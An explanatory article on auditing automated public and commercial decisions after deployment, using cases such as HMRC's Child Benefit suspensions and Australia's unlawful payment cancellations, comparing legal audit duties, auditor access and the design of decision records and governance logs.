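# Auditing automated decisions after deployment

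## What it means to audit decisions already made

Many organisations use software to decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or an insurance policy. Some of them, or the bodies that oversee them, later review those decisions to find out how many were wrong or unlawful and whether they treated groups unevenly. The auditor works mostly from records, comparing decisions that have already taken effect with a stated standard and reporting what went wrong. If the audit has any authority, the organisation then reopens the faulty cases. Ombudsmen, public audit offices, regulators and hired firms do this work, and a few laws now require it on a schedule.

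### Automated decisions and retrospective audits

An automated decision here means a decision about a person or case that software makes, or that a person makes relying on a software score or recommendation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making*, a guide for Australian government agencies, covers software ranging from programs that calculate a payment rate using a formula in legislation to tools that predict. Language models that read an application and propose an outcome also count. Rieke, Robinson and Bogen found in *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* that these decisions come from a mixture of human judgement, ordinary software and statistical models, and that a system's purpose and the policies around it often matter more than its technical details. An auditor must therefore examine the operator (the organisation that uses the system to make decisions) at least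 as closely as the vendor's product.

UK law uses a narrower definition. In the law-enforcement part of the data protection statute, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) counts a decision as solely automated only if no human was meaningfully involved in it. This wording has been fully in force since February 2026. The general rules are similar. *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, the law firm Wiggin's summary of draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, the UK data protection regulator), lists three conditions: a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved.

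That is a reasonable test for deciding who gets special legal safeguards, but it is an awkward boundary for an audit, because part of the auditor's job is to find out whether the human involvement was meaningful. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 people. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the UK's public spending watchdog, records HMRC's position that this involved no automated decision-making, since staff suspended each payment by hand. But a computer had picked out the cases for staff by matching benefit records with airline passenger data. Under the wider definition the suspensions are automated decisions, and an auditor can examine them without first having to establish whether the staff's involvement was meaningful.

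*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites a software engineering standard that defines an audit as an "independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, plans, specifications and the like. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) separates prospective audits, which examine a system before release or on situations that have not yet arisen, from retrospective audits, which evaluate past behaviour. A retrospective audit of automated decisions, then, is a systematic examination of decisions already made, against stated criteria, by someone who reports the result.

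### What tests, monitoring and appeals leave out

Operators have other ways of finding faults, and the Child Benefit case shows the limits of each. People who move abroad generally lose the benefit, and many do not tell HMRC. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified those who, according to airline data, had been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Experienced staff then checked payroll tax records and dropped the 12% of matches who appeared to still have a UK job. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and, according to the National Audit Office, found 61% of them ineligible.

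This was a good pre-release test, with real claimants and a random sample, but it only covered the process that the testers ran. When HMRC scaled up in August 2025, it relied on temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end. For trips to most European countries, it also sent claimants a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. Of the 23,794 people whose payments it suspended, HMRC later confirmed 59% as eligible and 38% as ineligible, with the rest still open. Some of the difference from the pilot may come from easier proof, because HMRC began to accept confirmation by telephone, without documents. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the general problem. After release, the data shift, people change their behaviour in response to the system, and a model tested on its own becomes part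 of a larger chain of software and staff.

Live monitoring is quick, but it covers only what somebody chose to measure. HMRC counted compliant and non-compliant claims and losses prevented, but did not directly measure what claimants went through. It also failed to notice that the travel data now went back five years instead of 12 months. This unplanned change did not show in the usual figures because the proportion of claimants who matched stayed about the same as in the pilot. The useful signal was the number of weekly phone calls as a share of active enquiries. This had varied between 2% and 10% in August, when numbers were small, then rose from 4% in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. HMRC then changed the process within two to four weeks of problems emerging, faster than any retrospective audit could have allowed.

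Appeals examine individual cases in the most depth, often with evidence that the operator never had. They depend on the person knowing that something went wrong and having the energy to contest it. Overall complaints about Child Benefit did not rise during the episode, and by April 2026 HMRC had paid compensation to 51 of the roughly 14,000 people who had turned out to be eligible. Appeals also rarely reveal wrongful payments, since hardly anyone appeals against a payment they should not have received.

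A retrospective audit can cover the whole class of decisions, including those that nobody challenged and those that favoured the person, and can judge them using facts that emerged later. However, Raji and colleagues object that audits after deployment come when a system has already hurt people, and they argue for internal audits before launch. Their objection is a good reason to audit both before and after launch. For example, the 2024 pilot could not replace a review of what HMRC did in 2025.

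### Five questions with separate answers

An auditor can ask five different things about a past decision:

1. Did the system do what its specification called for?
2. Was the decision correct on the facts?
3. Was it lawful?
4. Did the process treat groups of people alike?
5. Did the operator follow the required procedure, including any human review?

Whether an automated system works as intended is a separate question from whether its decisions cause harm. Raji and colleagues give the example of a power plant that produces electricity reliably but also pollutes.

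The clearest case of software following its specification but breaking the law comes from Australia, where job seekers who repeatedly miss compulsory tasks can lose their income support. Until April 2022, the law said that the responsible official "must" reduce or cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that someone had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the circumstances. The software was not changed, and it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, as its designers had intended in 2018. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations, which affected 964 people, were unlawful. The department tested its software against its own business rules before each release, but the Ombudsman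 could not establish that anyone had tested it against the law. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter.

Some of those 964 people might have lost their payments even if an official had weighed their circumstances. An unlawful decision can have the same outcome as a lawful one, so an auditor who only compares outcomes will miss it. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* describes two separate reviews, a legal one and one that checked the IT system against policy and business rules. The cancellation step had followed its design, but the second review, by the consultancy Deloitte, found the system so unstable that Deloitte could give no assurance about the decisions it produced.

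The Child Benefit case shows that people can match a system's criteria and the result can still be wrong. The matching used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry fitted the pattern. So did someone who cancelled a trip at the last minute, because the airline data recorded intended journeys. HMRC's view was that the legislation let it suspend payment whenever eligibility looked doubtful, and staff were involved in each suspension. HMRC could therefore claim to have passed the tests of legality and human involvement, even though most of the people affected were entitled to their money. There is a reasonable argument that a suspension is only a temporary measure and should not count as an error, and an auditor has to decide whether to accept it before counting errors.

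A rule can treat groups unequally even when it applies to everyone. People who flew from Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland and over the land border appeared in the data match never to have returned, so eligible claimants there were more likely to come under suspicion. About 800 of the claimants in the 2025 exercise lived in Northern Ireland. People also disagree about what counts as treating groups alike. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in false positives, meaning people whom the tool wrongly marked as likely reoffenders. Using the same data but a different criterion, the developer answered that the tool was calibrated, so that a given score corresponded to the same risk whatever the person's race.

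Procedure is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a breach doesn't show in the outcome. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision making mean* quotes the ICO's conclusion, after speaking with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment, without meaningful human involvement. An automated tool may well have been correct to reject an applicant as unqualified, but the employer would still owe that applicant safeguards it did not know applied. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

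### An invented agency and some working terms

Suppose a benefits agency made 100,000 decisions in a year. Its system automatically approved 80,000 applications, refused 15,000, and flagged the other 5,000 for staff to decide. All 100,000 are automated decisions in the wide sense, but the narrower UK test would exclude the 5,000 if staff had really considered them.

For each case, the agency should hold a decision record containing the inputs, the system version, the output, any human action and the final outcome. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes how the researchers Cobbe, Lee and Singh split the process into stages, from commissioning through model building and decision-making to investigation, to work out which records each stage needs. Actions that don't belong to any single case should go in a governance log, the dated record of what people did to the system. For example, HMRC staff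 agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to drop the early payroll check.

The sampling frame is the list of past decisions from which the auditor draws a sample. For the invented agency, it should contain all 100,000 decisions. If the list leaves out some cases, such as those that staff closed by hand, the auditor cannot learn anything about those cases from the sample. The auditor may also divide the frame into strata and sample each separately. The 15,000 automatic refusals would be an obvious stratum.

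An error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the number of decisions examined, and most confusion about it concerns the second number. If 1,500 of the invented agency's automatic refusals were wrong, the error rate would be 10% of automatic refusals and 1.5% of all decisions. Similarly, HMRC's 61% for the pilot was a share of the enquiries it opened. The National Audit Office also counted the matches that the payroll check had removed, which lowered the pilot's figure to 54%, and compared that figure with the 38% of 2025.

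Auditors seldom examine every case, so they have to say how far chance might have moved the result. Suppose the auditor draws 400 of the 15,000 refusals at random and finds 40 wrong, a rate of 10%. A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the rate in the sample and n the sample size. Here it gives 0.10 ± 0.029, or about 7.1% to 12.9%, which for the whole stratum means somewhere between 1,060 and 1,940 wrong refusals. If auditors repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval covers the luck of the draw and nothing else. Reviewers who misjudge cases, or records that have gone missing, can put the answer well outside it.

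A protected group is a set of people whom the law protects from discrimination based on a trait such as sex, race or disability. Its selection rate is the share of the group that received the favourable outcome. If 1,000 disabled people applied to the invented agency and 820 got the benefit, their selection rate was 82%. If that rate were lower than other applicants' rate, it would be a reason to look further, though it would not by itself show why the rates differ.

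### The order of the work

Raji and colleagues point to surveys of tax compliance in which a fixed, vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to get companies to accept the results. A more basic reason to set the standard first is that an auditor who picks it after seeing the decisions can pick one that the operator will pass, or one that it will fail. For decisions already made, the steps are roughly as follows.

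1. Settle the mandate: who is asking, which decisions and period the audit covers, which of the five questions it will answer, and against what standard.
2. Obtain access, and stop the operator from deleting or overwriting decision records and the governance log.
3. Build the sampling frame and check its total against other counts, such as payments made or letters sent.
4. Choose the strata and draw the sample.
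5. Re-run the sampled decisions, by feeding the stored inputs to the stored system, to see whether the same outputs result.
6. Trace the reasons for each decision and find out what the humans involved actually did.
7. Re-adjudicate: have a qualified reviewer decide each case afresh, and compare the result with the original.
8. Compare outcomes and errors between groups.
9. Estimate the errors in the whole frame, including those for which nobody ever observed the true answer.
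10. Report, correct the individual decisions, change the system and, where a fault runs through a whole class of cases, reopen the class in a look-back.

Audits often cover only part of this. DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* lists among its methods reading the legislation, technically evaluating the IT system and its logic, studying business rules and governance documents, and interviewing staff. Those methods suit questions about specification and law, but finding out how many decisions were wrong requires examining individual cases.

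An operator does not have to keep making doubtful decisions until the audit report is finished. The Australian department first heard in September 2023 that its cancellations might be unlawful and had draft legal advice to that effect in March 2024, but did not pause them until July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department should have acted well before then and had in effect passed the risk to the job seekers.

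## Who has to audit, against what, and with what access

An audit starts with a mandate, the document that sets out what the auditor will examine, against which standard and with what authority. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, written when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, divides the mandate into who audits, what they audit, why and how. The Fund worries that a vague mandate lets an operator take credit for an audit that could never have found much.

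### Fixing the mandate

An operator can limit an audit most easily by defining the system narrowly. If an auditor of HMRC's Child Benefit checks had been allowed to examine only the matching of benefit records with flight data, the auditor might have found little wrong, because the staffing, checks and letters that HMRC changed in 2025 would all have been out of scope. A mandate should cover the whole chain, from the incoming data to the letter that the person receives, including any part that a vendor runs. In one dispute over scope, described by the German Marshall Fund, human rights groups accused Facebook executives of delaying and narrowing an assessment of the company's conduct in India.

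The most detailed public rules on audit mandates are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. They apply to very large platforms and search engines, whose automated decisions include removing posts and suspending accounts, but much of their content would also suit a benefits agency. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires each audit period to begin where the previous one ended, so that no months go unexamined. The invented agency's mandate would also have to specify which date determines whether a case falls within the period. A claim filed in December and refused in January belongs to one year by application date and to the next by decision date. If the agency updated its software at New Year, the choice of date would affect the audit's result.

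Under the same regulation, the auditor sets the criteria and a materiality threshold before starting any procedure, and the report must describe later changes to the method. The materiality threshold is the amount of error beyond which the auditor's conclusion would change. For the invented agency, the criterion might be that a refusal is wrong if the applicant met the statutory conditions, and the threshold might be an error rate of 2% among automatic refusals.

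The weak point in the DSA rules is that the auditor bases the criteria on the controls and benchmarks that the platform supplies, although the auditor may criticise the benchmarks. The German Marshall Fund describes how this can go wrong in US privacy settlements, where the Federal Trade Commission often requires a company to obtain an outside assessment that measures it against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although several court rulings had gone against its services during the period. The Australian employment department's tests against its own business rules had the same weakness. It seems safer to take the criteria from the statute first and use the operator's own targets only as a supplement.

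The mandate also has to specify how certain the conclusions must be. DSA auditors work to a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. They give each legal obligation a positive conclusion, a positive conclusion with comments, or a negative one, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the obligations negative. If they can't reach the required level of assurance, they have to explain why. This format suits compliance questions, but it doesn't show how many people received a wrong decision, so the invented agency should also ask for an error estimate.

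An auditor also needs the right to obtain evidence. Platforms must give DSA auditors all the data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and access to IT systems, test environments and premises. Auditors can also question staff and have access to the platform's subcontractors. The platform and the auditor sign an agreement that lists the obligations under audit, the contact points for data requests, the timetable and a procedure for disputes. The auditor attaches this agreement to the report. A benefits agency would need matching terms in its contract with the vendor, since the vendor may hold the old software versions and much of the technical documentation.

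Finally, the report has to go to someone who can act on it. If the invented agency's report went only to the manager who runs the system, that manager would decide whether to reopen his or her own department's refusals. DSA reports go to the platform, then to the Commission and the national regulator. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, platforms must publish them three months after the audit is complete.

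### The main legal duties

The table compares duties that operators and vendors often mention together, although several aren't strictly audit duties. For New York City, Colorado and California, it shows the rules as first adopted, so operators there should check for later amendments.

| Duty | Who has to comply | How often | Must anyone examine real past decisions? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
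| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Vendors of high-risk systems | Throughout the system's lifetime | No, but vendors must analyse data on performance in use | Mainly the vendor; the monitoring plan forms part of the technical documentation |
| DSA, Article 37 | Very large online platforms and search engines | At least yearly | Evidence must cover the past period, but need not consist of individual decisions | Commission, national regulator, then the public |
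| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use certain hiring or promotion tools | Within the year before use | Usually, though test data can replace scarce historical data | The public, in summary |
| US guidance on bank models (2026) | Nobody is strictly bound; mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets | No fixed interval | No, though the guidance discusses outcomes analysis | The bank and its supervisors |
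| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | No audit schedule | No standing duty, but examiners can review loan files | The regulator, or a court |
| US insurance regulators' model bulletin (2023) | Insurers in states that adopted it | No fixed interval | No standing duty, but regulators can request records | The state regulator |
| Colorado AI law (2024 text) | Operators of high-risk systems | Yearly impact assessment and review | Not expressly | The attorney general, on request |
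| California privacy rules (2025) | Larger businesses that use software for significant decisions | Before starting, then at least every three years | No; the duty is a risk assessment | The state privacy agency |

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires "providers", the Act's term for vendors, to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance. Operators may supply some of the data. An agency that builds its own system counts as the provider, but one that buys its system has only a lighter duty, under another article, to monitor how the system runs and report risks.

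The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include benefits, hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Under Article 72, vendors check compliance with these requirements, so they will have little to check before those dates, even though the postponement doesn't name that article. The Commission will also publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, instead of the binding template that the European Union's *Chapter IX* originally required.

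The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a system that entered service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Vendors and operators of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the invented agency were in the EU and had run the same system since 2025, those rules might not affect it until 2030.

Article 37 of the DSA, the European Union's *Independent audit* rule, requires something closer to an ordinary audit. Platforms pay for an independent audit at least once a year, covering their obligations under the relevant chapter of the law and any codes of conduct they have signed. The European Commission expects the published reports to let outsiders compare platforms.

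US bank supervision has become less demanding. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the 2011 guidance on models and a 1997 guide for examining credit-scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sends the replacement guidance to the banks it supervises. The new guidance still discusses outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what later happened, but the OCC says it will not criticise a bank for departing from the new guidance.

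The new guidance also excludes generative AI, AI agents and fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. It would not cover a bank's use of a language model to assess loan applications, or a rule that rejects everyone below an income limit. Fair-lending law prohibits discrimination whatever the technology, but it sets no deadline by which anyone must look for it.

Australia has no row in the table because its federal government is still preparing the rules. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the work.

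None of the duties in the table requires a qualified reviewer to decide a sample of past cases afresh. New York's comes closest to using real decisions, but its audits compare outcomes across groups rather than check whether each applicant deserved the result. A benefits agency could comply with every duty that applies to it and still not know how many of its refusals were wrong.

### Who does the auditing

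Internal auditors usually have the best access. They know where the records are, can read the governance log and can question colleagues without a formal request. But they work for the organisation whose mistakes they are looking for, and it may never share their report with outsiders. These drawbacks matter less before launch, because the operator can still fix a fault without having to compensate anyone.

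Paid outside auditors are less dependent on the operator, but the operator normally chooses and pays them. Article 37 of the DSA prohibits fees that depend on the result, but the platform itself checks whether a firm meets the legal conditions for independence before hiring it. A paying client doesn't always get a favorable report, as Deloitte's review for the Australian employment department showed.

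Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, and the two lead auditors published a highly critical 89-page report in July 2020. According to the German Marshall Fund, the company's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of their proposals but not "every change they call for". The auditors had shown independence, but their mandate gave nobody the power to enforce the findings, and nothing else obliged the company to do more.

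The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. The office can also order a company to give access to an AI system, explain it and keep the relevant data, and can bring in independent experts and auditors. A company that resists may face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

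These powers cover only systems from a company that also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with several exceptions, and systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office can act against an operator only if the operator is also the vendor or belongs to the same company, so most benefits agencies and employers would deal with national authorities. Authorities that have audit powers may not use them. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) notes that data protection authorities may lack the resources for audits and usually choose other kinds of investigation.

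Public audit offices are independent of the operator and have good access to government records. The National Audit Office's investigation of Child Benefit drew on HMRC's internal decisions and weekly telephone figures, which an outside researcher would have struggled to get. Such offices usually report to a parliament and can't order an agency to repay anyone. Private banks and employers are normally outside their remit. Ombudsmen are in a similar position and rely mainly on recommendations.

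Academic researchers, journalists and campaign groups are often the most independent auditors, but they generally have the worst access. Zaccour and colleagues list several cases. The Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare fraud detection system. The UK government stopped using a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge, but never released further information about it. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, ended an investigation of Instagram under pressure from its owner, Meta. Some researchers obtain records through freedom-of-information requests or court orders, but this takes time, and the operator may still decide what the files contain.

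A public audit office would probably be the best auditor for the invented agency. It could demand the case files, would not depend on the agency for its fee, and would have a body to report to. The agency's internal auditors should still run their own checks, because an audit office has many other bodies to examine and may not return for years.

### How limited access changes the findings

Zaccour and colleagues tested how much an auditor loses when the data are incomplete. They distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest level, the auditor receives only totals, such as the number of right and wrong predictions for each group. At the next level, the auditor has individual records and either has the system's outputs or can query the system for them. In the third case, the auditor has individual records but no outputs, so must build a copy of the system from what is known about its design.

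Audits have relied on totals, individual records and a replica of the model. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only totals when it examined the tax authority's fraud detection for childcare allowances, and its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. ProPublica obtained individual COMPAS records through a public records request. In 2023 the French group La Quadrature du Net had neither a dataset with known outcomes nor access to the family allowance fund's fraud model, so it built a replica and tested it on made-up claimants.

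For the simulation, the researchers used public data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained one model to predict reoffending within three years and another to predict public health insurance coverage, using 70% of the records for training and the other 30% as audit data. They repeated this over 100 random splits and calculated the gap between racial groups with a 95% confidence interval. Then they damaged the audit data one way at a time and counted how many of the new estimates still fell inside the original interval.

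For reoffending, the gap was the difference between the two groups' shares of people whom the model marked as likely to reoffend. For insurance, it was the average odds difference:

½ × [(FPR₁ − FPR₂) + (TPR₁ − TPR₂)]

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without coverage whom the model wrongly predicted to have it. TPR is the true positive rate, the share of people with coverage whom it correctly identified. The subscripts stand for the two groups. Both models had fairly small gaps, so the researchers also made versions with very large gaps by assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. The table shows the lowest and highest results across these four cases.

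| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the original interval |
|---|---|
| Totals from all the audit data, with moderate random noise (ε = 1) | 100% |
| A random 30% of the individual records | 64% to 72% |
| A random 3% of the individual records | 18% to 24% |
| All records, with the model's least important input missing | 12% to 93% |
| All records, with 1% of the values for the top five inputs missing in the disadvantaged group | 49% to 95% |
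| Synthetic records, from three different generators | Under 1% to 7% |

This measure is strict, because an estimate can fall outside the interval and still lead the auditor to the right conclusion. But small samples sometimes reversed the conclusion. When the true gap in the reoffending model was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of the estimates from 1,000 records showed the wrong group as disadvantaged, as did 25% of those from 500 records. These error rates look high for an audit of a single, unchanging system, since the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a rate of about 1% with 1,000 records. The simulation therefore probably includes extra variation from retraining the models and resampling the data.

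A synthetic data generator learns the statistical patterns in real records and produces artificial records that resemble them, which protects privacy. But synthetic data performed badly because the generators lost much of the difference between groups. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, suggested equal treatment however large the real gap was. An operator who gave an auditor synthetic records could therefore look cooperative while hiding the differences the auditor was trying to measure.

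The totals did well because of how the noise works. Under differential privacy, the operator adds a random amount to each count so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. A smaller value of the setting ε means more noise and more privacy. With the method in this study, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 people at ε = 1 and about 28 at ε = 0.05. If the invented agency published noisy counts for its 1,000 disabled applicants, ε = 1 would hardly affect their selection rate of 82%, but ε = 0.05 could easily move it by two or three percentage points. Zaccour and colleagues found that small samples therefore need a higher ε, around 0.5 or more for 1,000 records.

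Auditing a replica of the model worked about as well as auditing the real outputs when the audit samples were the same size. But training the replica uses up most of the data, so for the reoffending model the auditor would need about 160% more records to get reliable results. The simulated auditors also knew the type of model and its settings, which an uncooperative operator might not disclose.

In a plain-language summary in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) advise readers to take a worrying disparity seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data tend to understate gaps. This advice fits most of their results, but when the system treated both groups alike and values were missing only for the disadvantaged group, the audit found a gap that didn't exist. An auditor should therefore compare how much data is missing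 in each group before interpreting a difference between them.

Auditors in the study also knew each person's true outcome and racial group, which real auditors often don't. The 2026 EU amendments partly address the lack of racial data by letting operators process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and only where strictly necessary. Previously, only vendors of high-risk systems had this permission.

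The study measured only differences between groups, and other audit questions need more than totals. An auditor could calculate selection rates from the invented agency's totals, but would need the application, the supporting documents and the reasons for the refusal to tell whether a particular refusal was wrong. Whatever the level of access, the auditor should choose which data to examine, because an operator could leave out the cases most likely to contain mistakes.

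## The records an audit depends on

Even with full access, an auditor can only examine what the operator stored. If an agency kept only the outcome of each case, it could count its refusals, but nobody could later work out why it refused someone or whether the refusal was right. The auditor needs decision records for the individual cases and a governance log for the system that handled them.

### What a decision record must hold

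Besides a case number and the exact time of the decision, each record needs the following fields.

| Field | What to store | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every value the system used, as it stood at that moment | Whether the decision followed from the facts the system had |
| Source and date of each input | For example, a tax file from 2 February | Whether old or wrong data caused an error, and who supplied the data |
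| System version | The exact release of the software or model | Which version to re-run, and which other cases a faulty release affected |
| Settings | Anything staff can change without a new release | Whether a change of settings explains why similar people got different results |
| Score | The number the system calculated | How close the case was to the line |
| Threshold | The cut-off in force at that moment | Whether the score justified the output |
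| Output | What the system decided or proposed | Whether staff followed it or overruled it |
| Human action | Who acted, when, what they saw and what they changed | Whether a person really took part in the decision |
| Notice | The letter itself and its date | Whether the person got proper reasons and enough time to appeal |
| Later outcome | Appeal results, repayments, new evidence | Whether later events showed the decision to be wrong |

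Operators can easily fail to preserve the inputs to a decision, because many systems store only a link to the person's file, which can change later. Suppose an agency refuses a claim in March because of a mistaken income figure, and the claimant reports a real pay rise in May. An auditor who opens the file the following January sees the higher income and concludes that the refusal was correct.

The source and date of the data matter just as much. If each of HMRC's decision records had included the period its travel data covered, an auditor could have discovered the unplanned increase to five years by checking a few records.

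*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) warns against relying on manuals and workflow charts to establish what staff did, since daily practice often differs from them. A security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) requires logs of important actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. This is a reasonable minimum, but an auditor who wants to know whether reviewers really thought about their cases will need more detailed logs of the reviewers' behaviour.

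Language models have more settings than older systems. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) includes in the audit record the template for the model's instructions, the settings that control how varied its answers are, the sources it can search and any filters on its output. Without these details, an auditor who has the right model may still be unable to re-run a past decision.

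In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) proposes also storing the options that the software considered and rejected, with the reasons. In a test on a public collection of rules for cloud software, this fuller record was enough to answer all six of Chernov's audit questions, while an ordinary log of approvals and refusals was enough to answer two. Chernov built the system and chose the questions, so the score doesn't prove much, but the idea would suit a benefits agency. If an applicant failed the test for one benefit but qualified for another, the record would show whether the system ever considered the second one.

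### The governance log and how it joins the decisions

The governance log covers changes that affect many cases at once.

| Entry | What to store | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Release or withdrawal of a version | Version number, exact times, what changed, who approved it | Which version was live, and whether anyone had authorised it |
| Change of threshold or setting | Old and new values, reason, approver | Why similar applicants got different results before and after |
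| Change of data | Supplier, period covered, fields | Whether errors began with the new data |
| Change in law or policy | Start date, and who checked the software against it | When decisions became unlawful, and who should have noticed |
| Test | The cases and results, including known faults | Whether the operator released the system knowing about a fault |
| Waiver | Which rule someone set aside, who did so, and until when | Whether a missing check was an oversight or a choice |
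| Change of staff or procedure | New instructions, training, checks dropped | Whether human review worked the same way all year |
| Complaint, incident or fix | When staff noticed, the cause, which cases they corrected | How long the operator knew, and whether it helped people already affected |

Recording changes in law would have helped in Australia. An entry for the April 2022 amendment with "who checked the software" left blank would have given staff and auditors a reason to ask about the missing check well before outside lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations.

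Operators often have much of this information, but it is scattered. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary bank whose mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version was live, how staff had configured it and who had approved it. The evidence is spread across configuration files, software logs and email threads. The researchers propose a single log that holds approvals, waivers and formal statements of compliance alongside technical events. Each entry includes a time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment.

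Version numbers and time stamps connect the two sets of records. For a given decision, the auditor finds the governance entry with the same version number and checks that the decision was made while that version was live. The auditor then looks for the last change to the threshold or settings before the decision.

Both keys, the version number and the time, are necessary. The version number alone isn't enough if staff changed the threshold without releasing a new version, or if they withdrew a version and later brought it back. During a gradual rollout, two versions handle different applicants on the same day, so the time alone isn't enough.

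The governance log and the decision records also have to use the same clock. Suppose the invented agency refuses any score below 400 and raises the threshold to 420 at 12:00 universal time on 14 June. The log uses universal time, but the decision records use local time, which is an hour ahead. One record shows a refusal at 12:30 that day with a score of 412. An auditor who missed the time difference would think the refusal was correct under the new threshold, but the agency made the decision at 11:30 universal time, when 412 still qualified. If the record had also included the threshold, as it should, the auditor would have noticed the mistake immediately.

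The combined log also lets an auditor check whether each version was approved before it started making decisions. The auditor compares the date of the version's first decision with the date of its approval.

### Two proposals for designing the records

Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if its records let someone assess both the individual decisions and the process as a whole. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which courts usually ask whether a public body decided properly rather than whether it reached the right result. They divide the process into four stages:

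- Commissioning includes defining the problem, assessing the impact and buying the system. The records include contracts, board minutes and the reasons for automating at all.
- Model building runs from collecting data to testing. The records should explain human choices, such as why the developers used school grades as a stand-in for student success.
- Decision-making includes deployment, use and consequences, such as how the operator told the person and what happened next.
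- Investigation includes audits and disclosures, with a record of who saw the evidence and when.

At each stage, the operator works out who may have to explain what to whom, and chooses its records accordingly. The information should be relevant to that explanation, accurate, complete, proportionate, and understandable to its recipients. Cobbe and colleagues oppose recording everything, because doing so uses storage, threatens privacy and can give an auditor too much material to review. But they also warn that incomplete records can make a fault seem to lie in the wrong place.

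An operator has to guess what an auditor will ask years later. There is little reason to leave a field such as the threshold out of a decision record, since it takes up almost no space and reveals little about the person. Proportionality matters more for records such as full transcripts or recordings of staff at work. Administrative law largely leaves aside whether a decision was right, so an auditor who wants to count errors also needs evidence about the facts, including later outcomes.

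*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) focuses on the software and calls for a stronger kind of proof. An authority should be able to show procedural regularity, meaning that it made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently in each case. The paper argues that publishing the source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The code of a machine learning system may show only how the system learned, not the rule it learned. Even if the rule is public, a person can't tell whether the authority used it in their case.

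Kroll and colleagues describe how an agency can use a cryptographic commitment to show that it hasn't changed its rules. Before deciding any cases, the agency runs its rules and a secret random value through a cryptographic function and publishes the result. This doesn't reveal the rules, but the agency can't swap them later because it couldn't produce different rules that match the published value. An auditor who later receives the rules and the secret value can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published one. Kroll and colleagues also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let the agency prove that an output followed from the committed rules without revealing the rules or the person's data.

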